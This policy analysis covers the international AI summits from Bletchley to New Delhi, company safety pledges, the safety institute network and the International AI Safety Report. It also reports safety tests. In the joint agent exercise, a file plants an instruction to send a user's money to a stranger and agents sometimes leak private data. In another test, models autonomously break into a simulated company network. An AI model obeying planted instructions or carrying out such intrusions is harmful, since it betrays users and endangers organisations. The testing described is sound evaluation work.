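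Anthropic made the most significant change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It now says it would consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar promises. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute has long campaigned for tighter limits on AI, so its reviewers were unlikely to be lenient, but SaferAI reached a similar conclusion after reading the documents.

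The Seoul text permits changes if the company explains them. Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues present as an example for others. The company was open about the change, as the pledge requires, but it gave up much of what step 4 had promised. It is difficult to see how a company can commit not to deploy a model whose risks it can't control and also make that commitment depend on its rivals.

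The companies could still have kept their promise, since all of them could afford to withhold a model. By changing it, they avoided the risk of falling behind a rival that had made no such promise. There is a reasonable argument for the change, though it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies made the promise. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may not be any safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops.

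In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They were asking for the kind of enforced agreement that the Seoul pledge did not provide.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most detailed public argument about whether a company broke the pledge concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competing models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later and said Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

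Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), dated 29 August, accused the company of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. The 63 politicians who signed it included members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. It asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model.

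Google rejected the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. The company said the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, but confirmed that it had not given the institute access before the release.

The letter makes three charges of unequal strength. The first is that Google should have tested the model before deployment with help from independent evaluators. The pledge requires a risk assessment before deployment, but companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and nobody has shown that Google skipped its own tests. The second charge is that Google was not transparent about its testing. The pledge commits companies to transparency but sets no deadline, so Google could answer that it did publish its reports, though late. Labelling the model "experimental" was a poor defence of the delay because anyone could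 use the model.

The third charge is the most convincing. Under the last paragraph of the pledge, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing their models. Google could have complied with a single sentence saying that the British institute had not yet seen the model. Instead it left journalists' questions unanswered for months and kept the promise only after campaigners and politicians complained.

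Nobody is responsible for ruling on whether companies have kept the pledge. In July 2025 the British government, which had announced it, was asked for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expects all endorsers "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether Google had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The government was relying on Google's goodwill for access to its next models, which gave it a reason not to press the company on compliance.

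The complaint may have helped the British institute get early access to Google's next major model, Gemini 3, although Google had also shared some earlier models with it. Critics could hold the company to specific wording in the pledge, which a vaguer promise would not have given them. Meta's equally brief model card for Llama 4 also drew criticism that spring, but no comparable letter followed.

### How much the pledge changed

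Three companies published their first frameworks before the pledge, so it cannot have been their reason for writing them. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened, so Seoul may have affected the timing, as Bletchley seems to have affected the timing of the companies' safety policies in October 2023.

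The evidence is much better for the nine that published later. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, says that over half of the frameworks were announced in 2025. All 12 were on METR's list by March, so at least seven companies announced their frameworks within about three months, with the deadline in the middle of that period. No other company on the list published a framework over the next nine months. If companies had simply been following an industry trend, some of the remaining ones should have published during the rest of the year, when the EU and California were also introducing rules on the subject. This pattern is what one would expect if the deadline caused the companies to publish.

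Companies that didn't endorse the Seoul text provide a rougher comparison. METR knew of none that had published a framework by December 2025. This is limited evidence of the pledge's effect, because companies already planning to write a framework had more reason to endorse the text than those that weren't. Still, without the pledge, some of the nine would probably have written their frameworks later or not at all. Cohere, Naver and G42 were under far less public pressure over extreme risks than OpenAI or Anthropic, and it is hard to think what else would have led all three to publish within nine months of Seoul.

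METR had proposed this kind of framework in 2023, and a few developers had adopted it voluntarily. The summit made adoption an expectation for the whole group and gave each company some assurance that its competitors would do the same, which the companies could not easily have achieved alone.

There is much less evidence on whether the frameworks changed how companies build and release models. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that most of the measures in their frameworks are fully in operation, but no outsider has confirmed this. The retreat from promises to pause suggests that the most demanding part of the pledge did little to constrain the leading companies once keeping it seemed to require a sacrifice. The companies' record fits the prediction from Downs and colleagues' model fairly well, since most endorsers published a document, which required little of them, and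 several then withdrew the promise that could have required a great deal.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. This will make it harder to judge the effect of the Seoul pledges from what companies publish, since they may continue to comply more because of the law than because of the pledges.

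## The network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Besides declarations and pledges, the first summits produced the network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which have continued between meetings. Both need money and staff every year, so it is fairly easy to see whether governments keep supporting them.

### Who has an institute and what it can demand

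Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and others followed over the next two years.

| Institute | Start | Published funding or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce it replaced |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
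| EU AI Office | May 2024 | – |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (planned) |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | January 2025 | – |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Possibly 200 million rupees to begin with |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

These figures cover different periods, and some are planned amounts, so they are only a rough guide to size. Still, Britain started with more than ten times as much money as the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

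Only the EU AI Office has real power over companies. It enforces the EU's AI Act, so it can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The other institutes mostly depend on companies' consent. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain set up its institute to monitor risks but chose not to regulate the development of frontier models. The American institute refused to release its 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether either company has kept to the terms.

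### The network and its joint tests

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had supported the plan at Seoul but did not join separately. Kenya joined without having an institute. India has announced an institute but is not a member.

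The United States was the network's first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the network's three priorities were managing risks from AI-generated content, testing general-purpose models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. At the launch, funders promised more than $11 million for research on the first priority. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that $3.8 million of this was to come from the US Agency for International Development. The Trump administration closed that agency in 2025, so researchers may never have received the full amount.

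Most of the network's published work has been on testing. Members have run three joint exercises:

| Date | Models | Tasks | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, answering from a given passage, general knowledge in several languages | Co-led |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Anonymised | Agent tasks in nine languages, and hacking exercises | Not listed |

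The first exercise was a trial run meant to explore problems of method, not to produce new findings about safety, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Participants used software from Britain and Singapore to run the same public tests on the same model. They learned that small differences in setup can change the results a good deal.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, names the two models tested, both of which anyone can download. Testers often use a second AI model to grade the first one's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the exercise as evidence that automated grading can be unreliable. The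 automated grades differed substantially from human experts' grades in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The forum represents large AI developers, so at least one of the network's results has reached the people who write the industry's testing guidance.

The third exercise was the largest, and covered AI agents that use software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its three kinds of task. In the first, a user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. The second was an ordinary job with a trap, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the job. The third was a vague request that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for instance by sending private information to the wrong person when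 two people had the same name.

The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English, slightly higher than in the other languages combined. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In the earlier exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best result was about 99 per cent.

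On the vague requests, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools, so a low pass rate partly reflects poor tool use. The dataset's roughly 1,500 tasks are mostly translations, and the sources that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 different tasks. UK AISI calls the results indicative and says that the two exercises used different models and topics.

The findings about method are more reliable. The grades from the two models used as graders differed from human grades on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all the better grader's errors were lenient, an agent with a true pass rate of 40 per cent would appear to pass 63 per cent of tasks. In the hacking exercises, faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that models failed, so the models may have been more capable than their scores suggested. A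 government that wants to rely on another country's tests needs to know about errors of this size.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. Members also worked in smaller groups. For example, South Korea and Singapore ran a further test of whether agents leak private data during routine work, prompted by problems noticed in the third exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

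This cooperation almost certainly resulted from the summits, since the plan for a network came from Seoul and no institute could have run a joint test alone. It is also easy, because nobody gains by cheating. Even so, the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises don't include the United States, which still chaired the network at the time. The new administration had taken office a month before the second exercise and probably just valued the work less.

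### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it sounded, because Britain had already kept bias off the agenda at Bletchley. The institute still tests for the two dangers that were on that agenda, misuse and loss of control.

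The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The department also told the centre to defend American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That task fits poorly with the centre's membership of a network founded to bring governments' approaches closer together.

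The new name marked a change in how the United States deals with other governments, but the centre's testing grew. The institute had formed a taskforce of federal agencies in November 2024 to test models for national security risks, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. The centre also signed access agreements with three more developers that month.

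The American centre was renamed a second time in October 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that the change followed President Trump's order that the government replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Because the order applied well beyond the centre, this renaming is even weaker evidence about the centre's work than the first. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate.

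The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain, which became the network's coordinator at the same time, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

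The new name describes the joint exercises better, since they had been about measurement from the start. But the network has lost some of its breadth. AI-generated content and risk assessment were two of its three priorities in San Francisco, and no joint exercise has covered either.

### From a test to official advice

The British institute, the best-funded, has moved well beyond checking how models answer questions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which it published on 1 December, reports on whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The institute spent five months building the simulated network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

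GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The conditions favoured the models because the institute switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do, but not how an attack on a real, defended company would go.

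The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told British organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet, fix flaws in the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027, an estimate based on the institute's work on how far such models lag behind the best ones.

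This is the clearest public case of official action based on an institute's results. The NCSC acknowledged that the measures themselves were not new, so the test changed only how urgently it recommended them. The advice is not binding, and the NCSC already worked closely with the institute, so it did not need a summit to get the findings.

Binding decisions are harder to find. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it later that month, but had no power to delay the release. OpenAI had already given the model its own highest rating for cyber risk, and the institute's results supported this. The month the results came out, Britain's business secretary rejected mandatory testing. Some decisions may rest on secret evidence, especially in the United States, where the taskforce tests models for national security agencies. On the public record, though,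 institutes have influenced advice and companies' repairs more than law.

France's institute has recommended that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Those questions would have been hard to answer for the joint exercises, because they dealt with testing methods and the third one hid the models' names. No government could have used the exercises to restrict a product. They were meant to make later tests more reliable, and governments have not yet said what they would do if one of those tests produced a bad result.

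### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Independent experts write it, and an advisory panel comments on drafts. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated panel members for the first full edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD.

The International AI Safety Report has a mandate to summarise the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, but it may not recommend policy. The first edition, for example, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act before the evidence of a risk is clear may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may find it is too late to act. It leaves that choice to governments. The ban on recommendations makes it easier for countries with very different policies to support the same text, but it also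 allows a government to accept every finding without acting on any of them.

Five publications have appeared so far:

- May 2024: an interim report, just before the Seoul summit.
- 29 January 2025: the first full edition, by 96 experts, before the Paris summit.
- October 2025: an update on new capabilities, mainly of models that reason step by step, and on how hard such models are to monitor.
- November 2025: an update on safeguards and risk management.
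- 3 February 2026: the second full edition, before the New Delhi summit.

The updates are useful because a yearly report on AI is soon out of date. The full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They cover more than the Bletchley agenda did, including the labour market, the environment and sexualised deepfakes, and this partly meets the criticism that that first summit was too narrow.

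The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which experts had prepared while Joe Biden was president, but not the 2026 edition. China, Britain and the EU backed both. The loss of American support is mostly symbolic, because American scientists can still contribute and the evidence is the same without an official endorsement. But the governments at Bletchley wanted a common account of the risks, and that account is worth less if the country with most of the frontier developers doesn't endorse it.

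Backing the report also commits a government to less than approving a summary from the UN's climate panel does. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. Bengio's writers have the final say over their text, so they can work faster and more freely, but a minister can truthfully say that the government never agreed to a particular sentence.

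The report has some documented uses. In 2025 scientists and officials who met in Singapore based a list of research priorities on it. That June, experts advising California's governor cited it in a study that state legislators then drew on for their law on frontier AI. This seems to be the closest the report has come to influencing legislation, and the link is indirect, because the experts used many other sources and the state was already debating such a law. A citation also shows only that someone found the report useful, perhaps to support a conclusion they had already reached.

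The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was meant to inform the discussion at the Paris summit. Less than two weeks after it was published, the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued there for putting growth ahead of safety. His view is compatible with the report, which does not say how to weigh the two. But this first big test must have disappointed anyone who hoped that agreement on the science would bring governments closer on policy.

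### Would governments have built them anyway?

Supporters can argue that the institutes and the report are the summits' most lasting effect. Both have survived changes of government and several changes of name, and both still produce work that people outside the summits use. Critics can argue that any state seriously interested in frontier AI would have started testing it anyway, and that the summits only gave ministers a date to announce the testing.

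The opposing view, that states would have done this work without the summits, is mostly right for the leading states. Britain had set up and funded its taskforce months before Bletchley. The EU needed an office to enforce the AI Act with or without a summit. In the United States, an administration with little interest in the summits' original purpose has expanded testing for national security reasons, and it would very likely have continued testing without a summit declaration.

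The summits seem to have mattered more in other countries. Japan opened its institute three months after Bletchley, and South Korea announced one in the month it co-hosted the Seoul summit. Canada promised money for its own in April 2024. These governments could have given the job to an existing regulator or a university, but within about a year they all chose the same kind of body and, at first, the same name. That suggests the summits influenced them, though they might have copied Britain and the United States anyway, as governments often copy each other. Singapore's institute is weaker evidence because Singapore gave the name to a research centre it had founded in 2022.

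Australia's case fits either reading. It helped launch the network in November 2024 without an institute of its own, and announced one only in November 2025. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that the country relied on researchers from its national science agency, companies and universities for the third exercise. Belonging to the network may have shown officials that they needed an institute. But when a commitment takes 18 months to have an effect, that effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of growing interest in AI generally.

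The case for the summits is strongest for what governments can only do together. Without the summits there would probably be no network, no shared guidance on testing and no report with nominees from 30 countries. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, and it probably would not otherwise have tested AI agents alongside Britain and Japan.

Since 2025 the United States has kept and expanded its own testing, which it had its own reasons to do, while dropping out of the joint exercises and withholding support from the report. That is roughly what the sceptics would predict. But the other members carried on without it, and Britain took over running the network, which suggests that the joint work has some staying power.

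Much of that staying power comes from Britain. It coordinates the network, and its institute provides the report's secretariat and is one of the few able to run a test like the one in December 2026. Canada, Singapore and the other members have led individual projects, but it is not yet known whether they would pay for the network and the report if Britain lost interest.

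## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: who endorsed which text

The United States and Britain declined to endorse the statement that closed the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. The New Delhi text was easier to accept because it required even less of governments and left out most of what the Trump administration dislikes in international agreements on AI.

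### Paris: a wider agenda

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10–11 February. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the new name as the clearest sign of a move away from safety and towards AI adoption.

The closing statement, which the Canadian prime minister's office published in full, lists six priorities: make AI accessible to more countries; make it open, ethical and safe; help it develop without a few companies dominating the market; use it to improve working life; reduce its harm to the environment; and coordinate its governance between countries. Most of the actions listed under these priorities had already started or consisted of discussion. In the clearest promise, endorsers "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate"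 a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, but UN members had already agreed to both in 2024.

The Paris statement does not mention severe risks, the main subject at Bletchley. Its endorsers commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they name are to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false information. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the statement does not mention thresholds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

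The official list has 60 names, made up of 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The website Climate Action gives a total of 63. The copy in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes UN bodies, nonprofits and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

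Governments and other bodies used the summit to announce several funds and projects:

- France announced Current AI, a foundation with $400 million to support public datasets and open-source tools.
- France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's telecommunications agency started a coalition on AI and the environment, which UNEP describes as a place for dialogue and joint projects.
- The International Energy Agency said it would open an observatory in April to collect data on AI's use of electricity.
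- The European Commission launched InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative that includes €20 billion for very large computing centres.
- President Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in France.

The two investment announcements involve by far the most money, but they are weak evidence that the summit had an effect, because investors plan data centres over months or years and can simply choose to announce them at a summit. The public-interest work is better evidence because it needed several governments to act together. Nine governments, including Chile, India and Kenya, were founding members of a platform for it.

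### Why two governments refused

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give one. Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusion.

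A speech a year later supports that guess. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up an atmosphere of fear. Both criticisms could apply to the Paris statement. It covers the environment, gender equality and inequality between countries, and its endorsers promised to start the UN dialogue.

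Britain did give reasons, which the minister Twycross (2025) repeated that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

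The complaint about security is fair, since the Paris statement hardly touches the subject. The complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote and promoted, was just as unclear about who should govern what.

Neither government seems to have suffered for refusing. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI, but ten months later Britain became coordinator of the network of AI safety institutes. Britain had also been able to choose what to join in Paris, where it signed up to separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The United States remained the network's chair until Britain took over, and its delegation was welcome in New Delhi.

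Britain did not obviously gain from refusing, either. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. But in September 2026 the White House tried to delay the British institute's tests of new American models.

A government faces mild consequences for abandoning a non-binding promise, and even milder ones for never making it. A government that dislikes a clause can therefore easily decline to endorse the text, which gives a host that wants many endorsers a strong reason to remove the clause.

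### New Delhi: seven pillars and no duties

The New Delhi summit was much larger. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that India opened it to 300,000 people and calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Safety was not one of the summit's core themes, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has seven pillars. Each comes with at least one voluntary product that governments "take note of" or "recognize":

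| Pillar | Product |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons |
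| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long, and is followed by "non-binding" three times. No government promises to join the network, fund the platform or apply the principles, and taking note of a charter does not commit a government to act on it. A government could therefore comply with the whole declaration without doing anything, so the declaration's depth, in Downs and colleagues' terms, is close to zero.

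Officials had finished nearly all the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' meeting. It matches the final text almost word for word, with the placeholders A, B and C for the endorsers' names. The main question left for New Delhi was how many governments would endorse it. According to Common Dreams' *US opposes AI rules*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was already a huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number". He hoped it would pass 80.

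On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration. Three days later the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest dated official figure is also 91, from the 16–31 March issue of the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The same page reports a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours.

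The foreign ministry's undated list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Colombia was probably the last to join, because it was not among the three additions in February and is missing from the 89 names in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

Of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, 51 had also endorsed the Paris statement and 39 had not. Seven countries that endorsed the Paris statement are missing from the New Delhi list, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

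### Rejecting global governance and endorsing the declaration

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He added that governments could put their own people first without joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. Common Dreams reported after the speech that the United States apparently would not endorse the declaration, but the country later did.

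The endorsement is consistent with the first of these remarks. The word "governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi text also leaves out gender equality, the UN dialogue and the scientific panel, and adds references to "national sovereignty" and "national laws". These changes brought the text much closer to the American position, which had hardly changed in a year. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's second remark, because the declaration imposes no duties and is therefore almost entirely symbolic.

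The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) said that by endorsing the declaration, the EU was reaffirming its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The declaration was vague enough that the United States could also endorse it while rejecting global governance.

Brookings suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the endorsement proves only that the administration will accept a text that requires nothing. The United States also had reasons to please its host, and refusing India's declaration would have been awkward. Kratsios used the speech to promote American AI exports and announced new financing to help developing countries buy them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica,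 an American-led group on AI supply chains, that same week, and called this a significant warming of relations after a dispute over Russian oil.

Britain's change of position is more puzzling. Its two objections to the Paris statement apply even more strongly to the New Delhi declaration, which does not discuss global governance and mentions the security of AI systems only in general terms. Britain does not appear to have explained why it accepted this text after rejecting the earlier one. It may have been more comfortable refusing in Paris when the United States also refused, though Downing Street denied this. Its priorities had also moved closer to India's. Before the New Delhi summit, DSIT's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry, promoted jobs and public services. It also announced British support for AI in 40 African languages and a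 computing centre in Cape Town.

### The companies' two pledges

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to DGA Group, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI endorsed them. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names three more Indian participants, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

Under the first pledge, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This required little new from two of the largest participants. Anthropic had published an index of how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. The pledge could matter more for companies that had published no such information.

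The second pledge is to test models in more languages and cultural settings, which addresses a gap that the safety institutes' joint exercises had shown. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first commitment of its kind and "clear, albeit nonbinding". But reports of the pledge mention no number of languages, minimum standard or deadline, so a developer could say it had begun after testing one model in Hindi.

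There is little public evidence of follow-through. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 guidance on multilingual safety tests fits the second pledge, but the institutes' findings, rather than the pledge, may have prompted it. Companies' reports on how people use their products are also ambiguous evidence, because some companies had published such reports before the summit. The Seoul pledges were easier to check because they required a document by a deadline.

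Observers also confused what companies had promised with what governments had promised. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says the declaration emphasizes usage data and multilingual models, but these appear in the companies' pledges, not in the text that governments endorsed.

### Four summits, clause by clause

Governments at Bletchley recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and ministers in Seoul specifically named the dangers of models helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The Paris statement mentions none of this and refers to safety mainly as one goal among many. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". Its closest equivalent is a sentence on deepening "our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI. Participants still discussed the subject outside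 the declaration. Brookings notes that Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi and that several groups held sessions on testing.

Checkable duties were always scarce. A clause counts as one in the table below if endorsers call for a particular new body, meeting or document, however firmly, and an outsider could later tell if it had not come about. General aims such as transparency, things that governments had already launched, and the next summit in the series do not count.

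The number of endorsers comes from the latest official list and includes countries that joined late. It covers states and intergovernmental bodies but not companies or nonprofits.

| Text | Endorsers | Checkable commitments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 30 (29 countries and the EU) | 0 | – |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 11 (10 countries and the EU) | 1: a network of AI safety institutes | It met that November |
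| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 28 (27 countries and the EU) | 1: proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | Apparently none published |
| Paris, 2025 | 60 (58 countries and two bodies) | 2: the UN dialogue and the UN scientific panel | Both now exist |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 (90 countries and two bodies) | 0 | – |

By this count, the Paris statement has the most checkable commitments, and all of them were met. But the UN had already decided to set up both the dialogue and the panel, so the statement probably had no effect on either. The Seoul leaders' network is the only entry in the table that a summit in this series both proposed and produced.

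None of the four summits produced a public account of what each government had done since the previous one, although even a short questionnaire would have shown who had acted. Governments at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024. In Seoul, ministers left the proposals on thresholds for the next summit to work on, but the Paris summit did not take them up. The Paris statement ends with a list of events at which governments could "follow up on our commitments", including a summit in Kigali and a UN conference in Geneva, but not the next summit in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration does not name any of the earlier summits. Its endorsers look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but they do not name a person or body to check whether anyone does.

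### Dilution or a fair widening

RUSI's account of Paris reflects the disappointment of people who had hoped to build on Bletchley. They thought governments had started a serious process on the most dangerous models and then let it become a general discussion of AI. The lists of endorsers give this view some support. India sought as many endorsers as possible, and a text for 90 governments has to be acceptable to those that want the least. Downs and colleagues would expect a larger group to produce a shallower agreement.

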